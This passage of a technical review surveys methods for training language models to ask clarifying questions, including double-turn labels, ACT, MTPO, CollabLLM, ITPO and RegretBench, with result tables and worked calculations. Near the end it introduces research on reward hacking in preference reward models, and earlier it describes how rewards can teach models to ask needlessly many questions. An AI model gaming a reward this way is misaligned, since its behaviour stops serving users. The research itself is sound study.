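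Double-turn training can make this worse because it selects the questions whose replies help most, including questions that draw out hints. There were many chances for this in the training data, since only about 10% of the questions in the dataset used for this stage have more than one distinct answer. Most of the others had a single simulated user, so the label depended on whether the exchange helped the model find a fact and had little to do with different intents.

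Some of the gain on these questions may not come from hints. AmbigQA's annotators missed some readings, and an extra detail such as a film's release year may help a small model recall a fact it already has. But the increase of 2.5 to 5 points on ambiguous questions is the fairer estimate of how much double-turn labels improved a model's ability to find out what a user means, though hints may account for some of that increase too.

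### Letting the model choose whether to ask

In a second experiment, the models could ask a clarifying question or answer directly. Zhang and colleagues first trained them on examples of both, then used double-turn labels to compare six questions and one direct answer for each request. A model that always asks takes two turns, compared with one for a model that always answers.

| Model | Average turns before | Average turns after | F1 before | F1 after |
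|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.12 | 1.56 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 | 1.40 | 1.57 | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma | 1.43 | 1.61 | 20.3 | 24.6 |

Llama 2 went from asking clarifying questions on 12% of requests to 56%, so labels given after the user's answer can make a model ask more. The researchers didn't train a matching model on next-turn labels, so it's unclear whether those would have made it ask more or less often.

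Asking at the right times accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Llama 2 scored 24.3 when it chose when to ask, and 23.4 when the researchers kept its overall rate of asking the same but chose the requests at random. The other 2.1 points of improvement over the starting model came from asking more often, or from better questions and answers.

Using the always-asking Llama 2 for a random 56% of requests and the direct version for the rest would score roughly 28, well above the 24.3 of the model that chooses when to ask. Training one model both to ask and to answer directly evidently made it worse at one or both, and this outweighed what it learned about when to ask. Llama 2's score with double-turn labels fell similarly, from 32.8 to 28.7, when the researchers merged the model that asks with the separate model that gives the final answer. A deployed assistant normally both asks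 and answers, so 28.7 is the more realistic figure.

A separate classifier, trained only to predict whether a request was ambiguous, agreed with the dataset's labels 59.0% of the time, and the double-turn Llama 2's choices agreed with them 53.7% of the time. A program that always asked would have done better than both, because 60% of the test questions are labeled ambiguous. The labels are also unreliable. For example, AmbigQA lists "When did the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb?" as ambiguous because it accepts both "29 August 1949" and "7:00 a.m."

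Yet when the classifier decided when to ask, the final answers were no better, with an F1 of 23.9 against 24.3. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *What Is a Clarification?* They distinguish the readings a question has from the readings a particular model can answer. One of their examples is "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that knows only the 1967 cast can't give the second answer, even if it asks which film the user means.

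Double-turn labels account for this because the model's own final answers determine the score. A model that can't name the 2016 cast gets the same score for asking a clarifying question as for answering "Sterling Holloway", so the direct answer is preferred. Zhang and colleagues reported a similar effect in the imitation stage. Llama 2 scored higher when trained on questions about differences between its own sampled answers (28.3) than on questions about ambiguities that people had identified (25.9). The benefit was smaller for the other two models, which were trained using Llama 2's sampled answers rather than their own.

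But exact-match scoring treats every wrong answer alike. If the user says they mean the 2016 film, a model that doesn't know the cast can admit it. Most users would prefer that to the name of an actor from a different film, but neither response gets any credit.

Comparing one question with one answer also leaves out replies that cover several readings. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tested such a method on database requests, one in five of which were ambiguous. The model looked for choices the request left open, then gave a main answer and showed the alternatives. A simulated user sent a second message only if the first reply didn't include what they wanted. Over 100 requests, the method took about 35 fewer user messages than asking a clarifying question and 15 fewer than giving a single answer. Zhang and colleagues mention this kind of reply as future work. Under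 their scoring, a reply that satisfied every user in one turn would tie with a perfect question, and the tie-break would presumably favour the one-turn reply.

### When the model can't use the reply

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists four conditions under which asking is ideal: a direct answer would be wrong, the question is relevant and the user can answer it, the model couldn't find the right answer without the reply, and it can answer correctly once the request is clear. A double-turn label tests most of these at once, because a question that fails any of them usually leads to no better result than a direct answer. The label is least reliable for testing whether the user can answer, because Zhang and colleagues' simulated users knew more than real users would.

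The last condition matters a lot in the two-user medal example, where the question wins only if the model handles both replies correctly. Suppose the model handles each reply correctly with probability s, independently of the other, and its guess always satisfies one user. The question then wins with probability s², which is 81% when s is 0.9, 49% when s is 0.7, and 8% when s is 0.28.

Su and Healey measured the last of these values for Llama 3, one of their two small models. The other, Qwen2.5, scored 18%. In a typical conversation from their dataset, a user asks for the percentage change in a dairy company's sales, the assistant asks which product, and the user says frozen kefir. The assistant then has to find two numbers in a table and calculate the change.

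Su and Healey conclude that interpreting the user's reply is the main difficulty. Llama and Qwen answered only 38% and 36% of the *clear* requests correctly, so the tables were already hard for them. When the models had to ask first, accuracy fell by 10 points for Llama and 18 for Qwen. Part of that drop comes from badly chosen questions, to which the simulated user replied only "irrelevant".

Asking is less valuable if the model asks the wrong question or misuses the user's reply. Suppose an unclear request has two equally likely readings, such as sales in 2018 and sales in 2019, and the model is as accurate on each as it is on clear requests. A guess will then be right half as often as an answer to a clear request.

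| | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right after guessing one of two readings | 19% | 18% |
| Right after asking, as measured | 28% | 18% |
| Right after asking, if as accurate as on clear requests | 38% | 36% |

Asking brings Qwen no benefit, even if the question doesn't burden the user. Llama gains 9 points of accuracy by asking, but with the earlier values (0.9 for a correct answer, minus 0.1 for asking a question), guessing is worth 0.17 and asking 0.15. If Llama had been as accurate after asking as it was on clear requests, asking would have been worth 0.24. Under these assumptions, the 10-point drop in accuracy between clear requests and clarified ones is enough to make guessing the better policy.

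Learning when to ask didn't teach the model to answer correctly afterwards. Su and Healey also trained Llama on brief reasons, written by GPT-4o, for asking or answering at each turn. When the model also received such reasons during the test, it made the right choice on 96% of ambiguous turns, but its final answers after asking were right only 13% of the time. Adding artificial turns to the training conversations worked better, raising accuracy after asking from 28% to as much as 35%.

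Other tasks give very different values of s. *AQuA* (2026) tested two small models on 100 highly ambiguous questions about images. After GPT-5 gave them one hint that settled the ambiguity, the models answered 80% and 73% of the questions correctly. The hint didn't depend on the models' own questions, which removes one source of failure in Su and Healey's test.

Asking can also be the main difficulty. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave search agents descriptions that fit both an obscure target and a better-known alternative. The agents could search the web and ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. GPT-5 did best of 17 models but found the target only 14% of the time. When it received the missing details at the start, its accuracy was 68%, so it could use the information but rarely obtained it. In a separate test, requiring at least eight questions raised its accuracy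 from 20% to 40%.

Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less from being required to ask questions. It usually failed by choosing the wrong candidate even after searching and asking questions, whereas GPT-5 mostly failed by answering too soon. Deng and colleagues chose requests for which the obvious guess is wrong, so asking helps far more often in their test than it would in everyday use. The models they tested are no longer current.

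If a model asks good questions but misuses the replies, double-turn labels will teach it to ask less. That may be the right policy for the model as it is, but the labels become outdated once its final answers improve. Developers would then have to label new conversations from the improved model, or it would keep avoiding questions that had become worthwhile.

### Training on the right action

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced another method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT). ACT starts from conversations in which annotators have decided whether the assistant should ask or answer at each turn. If the assistant should ask, the question in the dataset becomes the chosen reply, and a language model writes a direct answer as the rejected one. If it should answer, the roles are reversed.

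During training, the model also writes its own reply at each of these turns. If it answers when it should ask a question, or the reverse, its reply becomes the rejected example. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. The whole exchange becomes the chosen example if that answer is good enough and the rejected one if it isn't.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the same financial conversations that Su and Healey used. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only 50 of them. They then scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it chose between asking and answering, and on how closely its answers matched the correct ones after it had asked.

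| Training | Choosing to ask or answer | Answers after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT without continuing the conversation | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Continuing the conversation hardly changed the model's choice between asking and answering, but it improved the answers by 7 points. It therefore helped with the step Su and Healey found hardest, though their percentages use a different measure and aren't directly comparable.

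ACT relies on annotators to know when a question is needed, and Chen and colleagues name this as its main limitation. If annotators marked a request as needing clarification, the model learns to ask even when a guess would have served nearly every user. Double-turn labels instead base the value of asking on what each user finally receives, but they require a simulated user for each interpretation of the request and a way to check the answers.

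## Comparing whole conversations and sharing the credit among turns

Double-turn labels work best when there is a correct answer to check, such as the number of gold medals. Many requests have no such answer, and some take many turns to satisfy. A judge can still read two complete conversations and say which went better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to train an assistant on these comparisons.

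They do so partly because of clarifying questions. Like Zhang and colleagues, they argue that a rater can hardly judge a question without seeing how the conversation continues.

### Learning from pairs of conversations

In their setting, the assistant has two separate conversations that start from the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. Nobody scores the individual turns. The researchers look for a policy that no other policy would beat in such comparisons:

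π* = arg max_π min_π′ Pr(π beats π′)

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, it doesn't require each conversation to have a hidden score, so it still makes sense if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), makes the assistant compete against itself. Suppose the assistant could take turn y at point x in a conversation. Q(x, y) is the chance that the finished conversation would beat a fresh one by the same assistant, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each update then sets

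new π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(βη) · π(y|x)^(1−βη) · exp(η Q(x, y))

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting model, β is the weight on the penalty and η is the learning rate. In words, a turn becomes more likely if the conversations that contain it tend to win. If conversations in which the assistant asks about the medals win 60% of the time and those in which it guesses win 45%, then with η = 1 each update multiplies the odds of asking rather than guessing by about 1.16, ignoring the penalty and the pull towards the starting model.

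Shani and colleagues tested MTPO on a tutoring task. A teacher explains a topic, such as the periodic table, to a student who prefers to learn through lectures, class discussion, hands-on activities or creative work. The student's preference is much like an unstated intent, because the teacher doesn't know it but could ask. Gemini Ultra, a Google language model, wrote example conversations, and the researchers trained small models on them to play the teacher and the student.

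Gemini Ultra also chose the better conversation in each pair. No people gave labels for this task, although the paper has "human feedback" in its title. The researchers say their goal was to match Gemini's preferences.

They compared whole-dialogue training with two kinds of turn-level training. For *prediction labels*, Gemini predicted which of two possible teacher replies would lead to a better interaction. For *continuation labels*, they continued the conversation after each reply and had Gemini compare the results. The table shows how often each whole-dialogue method won against a teacher trained on turn-level labels, as judged by a smaller model.

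| Trained on whole conversations with | Wins against prediction labels | Wins against continuation labels |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model | 60% | 59% |
| MTPO | 61% | 60% |
| A variant of MTPO | 65% | 63% |

When Gemini itself judged, the MTPO variant beat the teacher trained on prediction labels 72% of the time with a 770-million-parameter model and over 90% with a 3-billion-parameter model. The reward model trained on whole conversations won 55% of the time with the smaller model and 82% with the larger one.

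The teacher trained on continuation labels was no better than one trained on predictions, even though the judge had seen how each conversation went on. Shani and colleagues suggest that these labels became outdated because they reflected how the teacher behaved before training. The labels also compared only replies at the same point in a conversation, so they couldn't show that a different opening would have been better.

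The researchers didn't count the teacher's questions, so we don't know whether any of this made it ask more. In the paper's two sample conversations about the periodic table, neither teacher asks how the student likes to learn. The student volunteers it, and one teacher refuses to change while the other agrees to try a discussion. The researchers also told Gemini to value teachers who encourage questions and students who feel free to ask for clarification, and to look beyond whether the student understood the topic. So the experiment supports training on whole conversations, but it doesn't test the argument about clarifying questions.

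### One label for every turn

A judge who prefers one conversation to another doesn't say which turns made the difference. The simplest solution is to give every turn the same credit. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, do this with recorded conversations. If r is the reward for a conversation, aₜ is the assistant's turn number t and hₜ is everything before it, they maximise the average of

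r · Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Every turn is multiplied by the same r. If the assistant asks which medals the user means, answers correctly and then adds "Let me know if you need anything else!", the question and the pleasantry get equal credit.

If the assistant sometimes asks and sometimes guesses in similar situations, comparing many conversations can separate useful questions from pleasantries. Useful questions will appear more often in good conversations than in bad ones, while pleasantries will appear about equally often in both. But it may take a lot of conversations to detect the difference.

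Suppose a question adds 0.05 to the value of a conversation, and everything else makes that value vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. We compare n conversations that contain the question with n that don't. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/n), so the question's effect equals two standard errors when

n = 8 × 0.5² / 0.05² = 800

Even with 800 pairs, the measured difference would be less than two standard errors about half the time. If the question added only 0.025, we would need 3,200 pairs for the same odds.

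These numbers assume that the judge gives each conversation an exact score. A choice between two conversations gives less information. The table shows how many pairs we would need if the judge always chose the conversation with the higher value, and if it chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with these values as scores. The last column assumes that everything else varies much less, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

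| What the judge provides | Pairs needed, deviation 0.5 | Pairs needed, deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| An exact score for each conversation | 800 | 32 |
| A choice, always of the better conversation | about 1,260 | about 50 |
| A choice that follows the Bradley–Terry formula | about 7,900 | about 6,500 |

Training adjusts the assistant after every batch of conversations, whether or not the result is statistically significant. Random variation pushes the odds of asking up and down, while the question's real benefit slowly raises them. The 800 pairs also don't have to contain the same question, because a reward model can learn from similar ones. But if it doesn't distinguish questions about clear requests from questions about ambiguous ones, the useless questions will hide the benefit of the useful ones.

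With enough comparisons, an assistant can learn about as well from choices between conversations as from numerical rewards. Shani and colleagues also trained an assistant to sell cars at the highest price. It scored 58.6 on average when it learned from choices between conversations and 58.4 when it learned directly from the sale prices. However, the price depends on the whole negotiation, and a single clarifying question usually makes a much smaller difference.

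### Starting both conversations from the same point

Much of the variation between conversations comes from things other than the clarifying question. Some users have harder tasks, and some conversations have already gone wrong before the assistant can ask. We can remove these differences by copying a conversation just before the assistant's reply and continuing it twice, once with the question and once with a direct answer.

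A standard deviation of 0.5 is a variance of 0.25. If 0.24 of that comes from the user, the task and the earlier turns, it is the same in both copies and cancels out when we compare them. The remaining variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1, so the number of pairs falls to

n = 8 × 0.1² / 0.05² = 32

This helps much less if the judge is inconsistent. In the bottom row of the table, the number of pairs falls only from about 7,900 to about 6,500, because most of the remaining noise comes from the judge. A developer would then need numerical scores or several judgements of each pair. Copying doesn't help if most of the variation arises after the question, for example because some users answer it clearly and others ignore it.

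A real person can't have the same conversation twice without remembering the first one, so this method normally needs a simulated user.

Mukherjee and colleagues use a limited version of the idea. They run three conversations from the same opening, subtract the average reward from each conversation's reward, and divide by the standard deviation. In their example, rewards all lie between 9 and 10, so training on the raw numbers would reinforce the worst conversation almost as strongly as the best. After the adjustment, training makes a conversation that scores 9 less likely and one that scores 10 more likely. This removes differences between tasks, but every turn in a conversation still gets the same credit.

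The adjusted version gave the most accurate answers in 7 of 12 tests. But the simulated user followed a fixed script, asking for a solution, then telling the assistant to think harder, then asking for its answer. The tests therefore show little about clarifying questions, despite the paper's title.

To assign credit in MTPO, Shani and colleagues instead train a network alongside the assistant to estimate, at each turn, how likely the conversation is to win the comparison. If the estimate rises from 50% to 70% after the assistant asks about the medals and the user replies "gold", the question gets credit for the rise, even if a later mistake loses the comparison. But the network learns from the same noisy labels, so it may need many conversations before it estimates a question's value accurately.

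### CollabLLM simulates what happens next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, compare continuations from the same point throughout training. They score a reply by simulating what happens after it. If h is the conversation so far, m is the assistant's reply and g is the user's goal, the *multiturn-aware reward* is

MR(m | h, g) = E[R(h, m, f | g)]

where f is a possible continuation and E is the average over continuations. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, and the researchers simulate up to two further turns, three times for each reply. This extends the double-turn label to a longer stretch of conversation. The reward R for the resulting conversation has three parts:

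R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

For code, task success means that the program passes its tests, and for a document it is how closely the text matches a target article. The second part penalizes the tokens, or pieces of words, that the user has to read and write. For code and maths, the penalty per token, λ, is 0.0005, so a clarifying question and answer totalling 25 tokens add a penalty of about 0.01, while an unwanted draft of 400 tokens adds 0.2. Many older spoken dialogue systems also penalized each turn, but this formula does not, so waiting for another reply adds no penalty.

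For the third part, a language model rates how engaging the assistant is. Under the paper's instructions for rating interactivity, the highest of three levels is only for assistants that ask "all relevant questions", and the lowest is for those that ask few. CollabLLM can therefore earn reward from a question both through the better result it leads to and through the rating for asking it. If the three levels are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, moving up one level is worth 0.5, half as much as solving a maths problem. Because asking is also rewarded directly, it is hard to tell how much of any increase in asking came from looking ahead.

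One of the paper's examples separates the two effects a little. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words, using a particular software library. The original model writes code that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. CollabLLM asks about the user's preferences first. Wu and colleagues scored these two replies in several ways:

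| How they scored the replies | Result |
|---|---|
| A language model rates the helpfulness of the reply | The code wins |
| Task success of the reply alone | Both score zero |
| Task success, length and interactivity of the reply alone | The question wins narrowly |
| The same measures after further simulated turns | The question wins clearly |

The helpfulness judge preferred a reply that looked complete but didn't do what the user wanted, which is the mistake next-turn judges are suspected of making. The task-success score favored neither reply, since neither had solved the problem yet. The interactivity rating was enough to put the question slightly ahead, and the simulated turns accounted for the rest of its lead. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often judges behave this way.

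They also trained separate models on these rewards for the document task. The models trained with rewards that looked ahead produced better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than those trained on immediate scores, even when the immediate score included all three parts of the formula. So accounting for later turns helped in a way that the interactivity bonus alone couldn't.

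In the training data, the multiturn-aware reward had a standard deviation of about 0.11 for documents. For code, it was 0.62 among the chosen replies and 0.76 among the rejected ones. By the earlier calculation, detecting a benefit of 0.05 would take about 40 unmatched pairs for documents and over 1,500 for code. The real numbers should be lower because the competing replies follow the same conversation, but the paper doesn't report how much the difference between their rewards varies.

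### What CollabLLM learned

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with the original model, both without added instructions and with instructions to ask clarifying questions (the "proactive" version). The table shows the results for the version of CollabLLM they trained with DPO on newly simulated conversations.

| Measure | Original | Told to be proactive | CollabLLM |
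|---|---|---|---|
| Document match (BLEU, 0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents (0 to 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, code (0 to 100) | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, maths (0 to 100) | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The paper's main result is an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the best baseline, but the absolute gains are small. On 200 maths problems, CollabLLM solved 33 and the proactive version 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Interactivity improved much more, but the training had rewarded it directly.

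CollabLLM also generated less text in all three tasks, so its questions didn't make conversations longer to read. The simulated users probably made questions more useful than they would normally be, because they were instructed to keep their early requests vague to save effort but had a detailed goal and could answer when asked.

The researchers tested whether the habit carried over to other tasks by taking a version they had trained only on coding conversations and asking it questions about short stories. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents, goes home, has dinner and goes to bed. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child.

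| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Original Llama | 16% | 10% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

The training clearly made CollabLLM more willing to ask clarifying questions, and it seems to have made the model somewhat better at choosing when to ask. If training had multiplied the odds of asking equally for ambiguous and clear questions, CollabLLM would have asked for clarification on about 38% of the clear ones, but it did so on 28%. That is still a lot of unnecessary clarifying questions, and the test didn't measure whether asking led to better answers.

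### A study with real users

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with CollabLLM, the original model or the proactive version. Before they started, the participants made notes about what they wanted. They rated the assistant after every three exchanges and rated the document and the whole interaction at the end. Unlike many preference judges, they therefore had some idea of their own intent and had experienced the full conversation.

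Users rated CollabLLM higher than the original model. 57% of its users rated their documents "very good", compared with 39% for the original model, and 64% found it highly engaging, compared with 43%. According to the paper, user satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time. With about 67 people per assistant, the gap in "very good" ratings is about two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

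The original model's ratings fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while ratings for both of the assistants that asked more questions rose over time. The comparison therefore moved in favour of asking as people saw more of the conversation, as we would expect if the benefits of questions come later.

The users' comments suggest that the quality of the questions mattered. One person liked that CollabLLM made them think of things they "never thought of". Another complained that the proactive version "asked me the same questions over and over", a problem GPT-5.4 also had when researchers told it to ask more. Even CollabLLM asked one person to repeat information they had already given. People took longest with the proactive version and 15.6% less time with CollabLLM.

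The study is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate how people rate clarifying questions. CollabLLM differed from the original model in other ways, such as making more suggestions, and the paper doesn't report how many questions each assistant asked. The rating scale's description of a good assistant also included useful "follow-up questions", which may have led participants to favour them.

Participants also had to complete at least eight exchanges, whichever assistant they used. A clarifying question normally adds a turn for the user, but here it often filled one they had to complete anyway. Someone who only wants a single fact, such as how many medals the US won, would probably be less patient with a clarifying question.

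### Dividing the outcome among the turns

Simulating several continuations of every reply takes a lot of computation. In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead run each conversation to the end, then estimate how much each turn contributed to the outcome.

Their method, ITPO, trains a second language model on the same conversations. For each token the assistant wrote, they compare the probability p that this model gives it with the probability p₀ under a fixed starting model. They add up β log(p/p₀) over all the tokens in turn k to get the turn's score, Eₖ. They train the second model so that the total of these scores predicts how well the conversation turned out. A turn therefore scores highly if it is typical of successful conversations. In the normalised version of ITPO, the reward for turn k is its share of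 the outcome R:

reward for turn k = R × exp(Eₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Eⱼ/T)

T controls how unequal the shares are, and Wang and colleagues set it to 0.4. Suppose a successful conversation has an outcome of 1, and its three assistant turns have scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first turn gets 58% of the reward and each of the others gets 21%. With a very large T, each turn would get about a third, and with T close to zero, the first would get nearly everything.

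ITPO rewards a good question more than a pleasantry, but only if the conversation succeeds, because it divides the reward for the outcome, R, among the turns. If the user replies "gold" and the assistant still answers 121, R is zero and so is the reward for every turn. Training compares that zero with the rewards at the same turn in other conversations from the same prompt. If some of those succeeded, the question becomes less likely, even though the mistake came later. CollabLLM's interactivity rating, by contrast, can reward a question even if the task fails.

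Wang and colleagues tested it on maths tutoring, document writing and medical consultations, with a 3-billion-parameter model as the assistant and a larger model simulating the user. The table compares ways of dividing credit for the outcome among the turns, all using the same training method.

| How the turns shared the outcome | Maths problems solved | Document match (BLEU) | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
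| No training | 25.8% | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Every turn got the full outcome | 29.1% | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares | 30.0% | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| A language model assigned the shares | 28.9% | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Normalised ITPO | 32.5% | 44.8 | 69.2 |

ITPO did best on all three tasks, but most of the improvement in diagnosis came from training of any kind. Giving every turn full credit for the outcome already raised the diagnosis score from 25.5 to 65.1, so dividing the credit more carefully helps but is not essential. This may be partly because training repeated each opening eight times, which removed the differences between tasks.

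The researchers also checked whether the turn rewards matched human judgment. Three experts chose the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and normalised ITPO matched 48 of their 64 choices. Random guessing would match about 16. Gemini 3 Pro, which only read the conversations, matched 58, so a strong language model identified these turns better than a reward derived from outcomes. The language model that assigned the shares in the table was much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro.

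In a maths example from the paper, ITPO consistently ranked the tutor's first reply highest from early in training, which the researchers interpret as a sign that resolving ambiguity early is important. A useful clarifying question should get this kind of credit, but the researchers don't report the average reward for questions or whether the assistant asked more of them after training.

Their set-up also made asking unusually worthwhile. The simulated maths student knew the full problem but revealed it bit by bit, with instructions to let the assistant ask for what it needed. The assistant had instructions to always ask when something was unclear. An assistant that guessed would often have been solving the wrong problem. With the medal request, a guess might well be right, and the experiment doesn't show what an assistant would learn from the method in that case.

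### Reward models that judge several turns

CollabLLM and ITPO both need a measure of success for each conversation, such as a correct answer or a target document. When there isn't one, developers can use a reward model that reads the whole conversation. But such a model may have learned to judge only the last reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that most pairs in common preference datasets either have a single turn or differ only in the final one.

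Suppose both conversations in a pair begin with "All medals or only gold?" and the reply "gold", but one ends with 46 and the other with 121. A preference for the first shows that 46 is the better answer, but not whether the question was a good idea, because both conversations contain it. Such pairs give a reward model no evidence about the turns they share, even when its input includes the whole conversation.

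MUSIC creates pairs that differ over several turns. It takes the beginning of an existing conversation and continues it twice, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. In the chosen version, the assistant answers the user normally, while in the rejected version it invents a slightly different request at each turn and answers that instead. Li and colleagues added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on them.

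To test it, they had an assistant write two, four or eight possible replies at each of three turns, and the new reward model picked one each time. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations. It preferred the ones guided by the new reward model to those guided by a model trained only on the ordinary pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of replies. Gemini had also generated the training pairs, so some of this improvement may reflect Gemini's own biases. Accuracy on RewardBench, which consists mainly of single-turn comparisons, also rose slightly, from 85.7% to 87.2%.

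In the rejected conversations, the assistant keeps answering requests that the user didn't make, which is a kind of misunderstanding. A reward model trained on them should learn to penalise an assistant that misreads what the user has written. But the good conversations avoid this by following the user's words more closely, and nothing in the method makes the assistant ask what the user meant. Both "121" and "46" are answers to reasonable readings of the medal request, so this training does little to make the reward model prefer a question to either guess.

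The training conversations also probably contain few examples of a clarifying question leading to a better answer, because the simulated user was told at every turn to produce the next *question* the user would ask. A person asked "All medals or only gold?" would answer, and one given the wrong number might write "no, I meant gold", but a simulator that followed its instructions would do neither.

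Even a reward model trained on such examples could undervalue a clarifying question if developers used it as Li and colleagues did in their test. Their model was trained on longer conversations, but it had to select each reply before the user responded, so it could judge only the next turn. Simulating a few turns after each reply and scoring the results, as CollabLLM does, would let the reward model take into account what the question achieved.

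## When the reward produces too many or too few questions

Even a reward that covers the whole conversation has to balance a right answer against the effort of getting it. If each question lowers the reward too much, training teaches the assistant to guess. If questions lower it too little, or raise it in themselves, as they do under CollabLLM's interactivity rating, the assistant can learn to ask too many.

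### One score for the whole conversation

*One More Turn, Less Regret* presents RegretBench, a benchmark that gives each conversation a single score. Every test item consists of an ambiguous request, a list of possible intents and the details that distinguish them. One request is "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", because several forts share the name. The software picks one of the intents at random and passes it to a simulated user, played by GPT-5 Nano. The assistant sees only the request, and may ask up to five questions in its own words before it answers. The score is

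R = U − λN − P

U is 1 if the assistant settles on the right intent and 0 if it doesn't. N is the number of tokens the assistant writes, and λ is the penalty per token. P is the total penalty for unhelpful turns, such as a question that addresses none of the distinguishing details or asks about something the user has already settled. The assistant also gets a penalty when the user's reply is vague or off-topic, even if the question was good.

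Suppose the user in the medal example is asking about gold medals. The table shows hand-calculated scores for three conversations, assuming 10 tokens for each assistant message and a penalty of 0.1 for each useless question. The two per-token penalties are only illustrative.

| What the assistant does | Tokens | Useless questions | Score at 0.002 per token | Score at 0.02 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
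| Answers "121" | 10 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.20 |
| Asks "All medals or only gold?", then answers "46" | 20 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Asks that and three more questions, then answers "46" | 50 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

The conversation with one good question scores highest under either penalty per question. Under the higher penalty, the conversation with four questions scores below the wrong guess, even though the user ends up with the right number. A developer who trained with that penalty would teach the assistant that a quick wrong answer is better than a right one that takes several questions to reach.

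The formula counts only what the assistant writes, so N doesn't increase when a user has to type a long explanation in reply to "Can you clarify?" The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the main advantage of a specific question, which is that the user can answer it in a word.

### How the price changes the ranking

The benchmark's main test uses open-domain factual questions and a cooperative user. The table shows five of the models. We can adjust each published score by the model's average token cost to get scores for the other prices.

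| Model | Found the right intent | Questions asked | Score if tokens are free | Published score | Score at double the price | Score at five times the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 75% | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.22 | −0.44 |
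| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | 0.35 | −4.24 | −8.82 | −22.57 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 score almost the same at the published length penalty. Gemini finds the right intent more often and GPT-4.1 writes less, so any reduction in the penalty puts Gemini ahead of GPT-4.1, and any increase does the reverse. At five times the published penalty, DeepSeek moves slightly ahead of both, although it gets the intent wrong a quarter of the time. These calculations keep the models' behaviour fixed, but a model trained with a different penalty would also change how often it asked questions.

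K2-Think V2 found the right intent about as often as DeepSeek, but it scored far lower than a model that always gave short wrong answers would have. The researchers attribute its low score to excessive turns, high costs and penalties. It asked 3.4 times as many questions as GPT-4.1, but its token cost was 40 times as high, so it must also have written far more per turn. Even with no token cost, it would have scored only 0.35 because of its many penalties.

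The paper calls GPT-4.1's score "nearly optimal", which is too generous. The researchers compare each model with a reference planner, a program that chooses questions from the benchmark's own list of distinguishing details. Regret is the planner's score minus the model's, and normalised regret divides this by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. Zero means the model did as well as the planner, and one means it did no better than the best immediate answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a normalised regret of 0.56 and GPT-4.1 had 0.58, so both achieved less than half of the planner's gain over the best immediate answer. The planner is a demanding standard, though, as it averaged almost 1, the highest possible score, partly because it had the possible intents in advance.

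K2-V2, a model related to K2-Think V2, had the opposite fault. It almost never asked questions, and it found the right intent only 39% of the time. Guessing works badly here because the researchers removed questions with one dominant reading, such as "What is Neymar known for?" Guessing would do less harm in ordinary chat, where many requests have an obvious reading.

### When a reward model favours questions

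Next-turn labels don't always discourage questions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to write a counsellor's replies to patients. Their reward model, trained on about 30,000 samples of clinical psychologists' preferences, predicted which single reply a psychologist would prefer.

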